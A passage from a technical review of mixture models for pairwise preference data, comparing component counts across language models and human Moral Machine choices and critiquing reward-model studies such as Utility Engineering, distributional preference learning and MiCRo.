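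They summarised a fit by its effective number of components, exp(−Σ *α*_g log *α*_g), where *α*_g is the share of component *g*. Three equal components give 3, while shares of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6.

| Chooser | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
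| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

(An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly.)

The number of components varies widely even within one model. OLMo has a single component for half-lives and nearly five for cities. Gemma 4 has a single component on three tasks, yet the transitivity test rejected a single scale on those tasks too. On Moral Machine its average excess shortfall was about 3.3 points, larger than the 2.6 points for GPT-OSS, which has nearly four components. So something other than several orderings must cause some of the violations, unless the test rejects too easily. The team's argument for using Borda scores assumes that the items' true scores are close together, which may not hold when a model nearly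 always gives the same answer.

The counts near five are the least reliable, because five was the maximum. In simulations, the fitted scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the true scores when there was one component and 0.95 when there were five, with most of the error in the smaller components. Chawla and colleagues describe recovery as faithful up to four components, although they simulated only one, two, three and five. Recovery failed when most choices were coin tosses, or when there were many components with similar scores. All the simulated data came from the mixture model, so they can't show how many components the method would report for a chooser with one ordering and correlated noise.

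### Three components in human moral choices

The largest component of the human Moral Machine data, with 59% of comparisons, favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A second component, with 26%, favors saving law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The team does not interpret the remaining 15%. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

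These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people. The mixture draws a component separately for each comparison, regardless of who made it, so the same result could come from three groups of people who each follow one principle or from individuals who switch between principles. The identifiability theorem for pooled pairs covers only two components, so we don't know whether even unlimited data of this kind would identify a mixture of three.

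### Predicting pairs the mixture has not seen

Chawla's team divided the pairs into five parts, fitted the models to four and predicted the choice rates in the fifth. They compared the mixture with a standard Bradley–Terry model and with a single component that could also choose at random. The mixture matched or beat both in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. These predictions are the team's best evidence, because neither overfitting nor the random letters would help predict a new pair.

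The gains were small or absent for jokes and cities. The team attributes this to nearly unimodal fits, in which one component dominates. But their counts show several components in five of the seven models for jokes and in four for cities. If those components barely improve predictions, we have little reason to treat them as separate orderings. The cross-validation also left out the human data, so nobody has tested the 59–26–15 split this way.

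Even a real gain in prediction may have a simpler explanation than several orderings. In DeepSeek-R1's fit for cities, two components with a combined share of 41% rank Denver third, nearly level with New York, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items. A single scale could represent similar confusion by giving Denver's utility a much larger spread than the other cities', which adds one number to the model instead of a new set of scores.

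### One Thurstone scale per language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a scale of this kind. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid striking the Earth. They used Thurstone's Case III, which gives each outcome its own spread.

Chawla and colleagues cite this work as an example of a single ordering with identically distributed noise, but its separate spreads mean the noise isn't identically distributed. A Case III model can violate strong transitivity, as in the example with rates of 87%, 54% and 69%. Chawla and colleagues' test therefore doesn't reject Case III, and their cross-validation doesn't include it. Comparing Case III directly with the mixture would be more informative than another comparison with Bradley–Terry.

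Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. The team concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

These results don't rule out a mixture, because the team scored its predictions against majority choices. If the three human components from Moral Machine each chose without noise, the 59% component would determine every majority choice. Its ordering alone would then predict all of those choices, with no cycles, even though 41% of the comparisons would come from other orderings. The outcomes also differ greatly in value, so fewer pairs are close enough in value for a cycle to appear.

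*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to all 10,296 pairs among 144 scenarios, with ten answers per pair, and also measured accuracy against the majority answer for each pair. Analysts looking for several orderings would have to check how well the model predicts the choice rates for each pair.

### What a mixture can add to a reward model

In the population described earlier, 30% of annotators prefer A by a reward gap of 4 and 70% prefer B by a gap of 1. The table shows how often the best possible prediction of an annotator's choice would be correct.

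| What we know about the annotator | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% |
| One earlier answer to the same question | 71% |
| The annotator's group | 81% |

For an anonymous annotator, a mixture does no better here than a single Bradley–Terry model, since both can match the pooled rate. It predicts anonymous choices better only when the pooled rates for different pairs don't fit one scale. In Condorcet's cycle, for example, a mixture would be right 67% of the time and a single model 50%. Otherwise, the gain comes from learning something about the annotator.

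In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when annotators belong to different groups. Their proof relies only on the model making the same prediction for every group, so the same error applies to a mixture that isn't given the annotator's group. The theorem therefore shows the value of information about annotators, not the value of mixtures.

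Using several reward networks also doesn't necessarily produce a mixture. If a developer averages their scores and then applies the logistic curve, the result is still a single reward. A mixture averages the probabilities instead. In our population, averaging the scores predicts that A wins 62% of the time, while averaging the probabilities gives the correct 48%. A design called "mixture of experts" may average either scores or probabilities.

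### Earlier models of varied rewards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. One version gives each response a normal distribution with its own average and spread, so it is Case III with a neural network supplying the parameters. The other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. Neither version models groups, so neither can represent that the people who like one response also like another.

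They trained the models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators were asked to pick the more helpful answer in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model, trained on both halves | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
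|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by average reward made both new models worse on jailbreaks than the single reward. The improvement came from ranking each response by the lowest 1% of its reward distribution, which penalises answers that are helpful but harmful. The two groups were sets of instructions rather than people with different tastes. The researchers knew which group each comparison came from, so they could have trained a separate reward for each group.

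Two methods from 2024 use information about individual annotators. *Variational preference learning*, by Poddar and colleagues, uses a network to encode a few of a user's comparisons as a hidden vector, which adjusts the reward. In tests with language models, it predicted choices more accurately than a single reward or distributional preference learning. But the researchers constructed the users by assigning each one a rating criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness.

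PAL, by Chen and colleagues, models each user as a blend of a few typical users. The team reported accuracy competitive with strong baselines on comparisons of summaries and of images, and on partly synthetic data based on personas. They also warned that strict labelling instructions can remove differences between annotators before any model is fitted.

### MiCRo and its baselines

Shen and colleagues attached several reward heads to a fixed reward model with 3 billion parameters. Each head is a linear function that maps the model's internal representation of a response to a score. A small network called a router sets the weight of each head based on the prompt. They trained the heads and router as a Bradley–Terry mixture on unlabelled comparisons, then tuned the router on 50 examples for each criterion, with the criterion written into the prompt.

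The team again constructed the groups. HelpSteer2 rates responses on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR uses nine, such as humour and scientific rigour. The team turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons and pooled them as if different people had made them. The table shows the percentage of test choices each model predicted correctly, averaged over the criteria.

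| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 |

The 16-point gain on RPR is large only because the baseline is weak. A single reward model trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons, scored 80.0% on the same test without any RPR training data. MiCRo's best result in the table is 2.2 points higher. The test has only 699 pairs across the nine criteria, so each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

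The fixed-weight mixture's score of 78.4% after training on RPR is also doubtful, because its results on all nine criteria are identical to those reported after training on HelpSteer2. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the fixed-weight mixture scored 60.6% on RPR, slightly below the single reward's 62.2%. We would expect this of a mixture that receives no information about what the user wants.

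MiCRo also had information that the single reward lacked, because only MiCRo's router was trained on examples labelled with a criterion. A fairer baseline would tune a single reward on the same examples, with the criterion in the prompt.

Shen and colleagues ran one comparison that separates the effect of the mixture from that of the extra information. HyRe, an existing method, uses 16 labelled test examples per criterion to choose the weights on a set of heads. With ordinary heads, each trained on the Bradley–Terry loss, it scored 73.3% on HelpSteer2 and 68.2% on RPR. With MiCRo's heads, it scored 78.8% and 89.7%. Mixture training, unlike ordinary training, therefore seems to have produced heads that specialise in different criteria. It may not find equally distinct groups among real annotators, because people don't usually judge answers on one criterion at a time.

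*PrefMoE* (2026) applies a mixture of experts to comparisons between short sequences of an agent's actions. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each known user instead of looking for hidden groups.

### Separating the mixture from other sources of gain

A mixture may beat a single reward for reasons unrelated to groups with different tastes. Checking each reason requires a different baseline.

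| Other explanation | Baseline that would test it |
|---|---|
| More parameters | An ensemble with as many heads, trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss |
| More information about the user | A single reward with the same context and the same tuning examples |
| Some annotators are more careful than others | A single reward with a separate slope for each annotator |
| Some items have unstable or correlated utilities | Case III or correlated probit |
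| Pairwise patterns that no single scale fits | The General Preference Model, with a similar number of parameters |

It is easy to mistake annotators who differ in care for annotators who differ in taste. Suppose all annotators agree that A is better than B, but careful ones choose A 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. A mixture would find two groups, and knowing an annotator's group would improve predictions. A single reward with one slope *s*_i per annotator, *F*(*s*_i(*u*_A − *u*_B)), would capture the same pattern. If the mixture still predicts better than this model, the groups probably disagree about which answers are better.

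Researchers can test whether annotator identity matters by randomly reassigning the comparisons to different annotators and refitting the mixture. Any gain that remains can't come from stable differences between people. They should also test the mixture on new annotators, using a few of each person's answers to estimate the group and the rest to score the predictions. A single reward model should be tuned on the same few answers. Otherwise, the mixture may predict better only because it had more data about each person.

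The measured gain can also depend on the scoring rule. If a mixture gives an answer a 60% probability and a single reward gives it 90%, accuracy counts both predictions as correct whenever the annotator chooses that answer. The logistic loss on held-out choices differs between them, so it can show improvements that accuracy misses.
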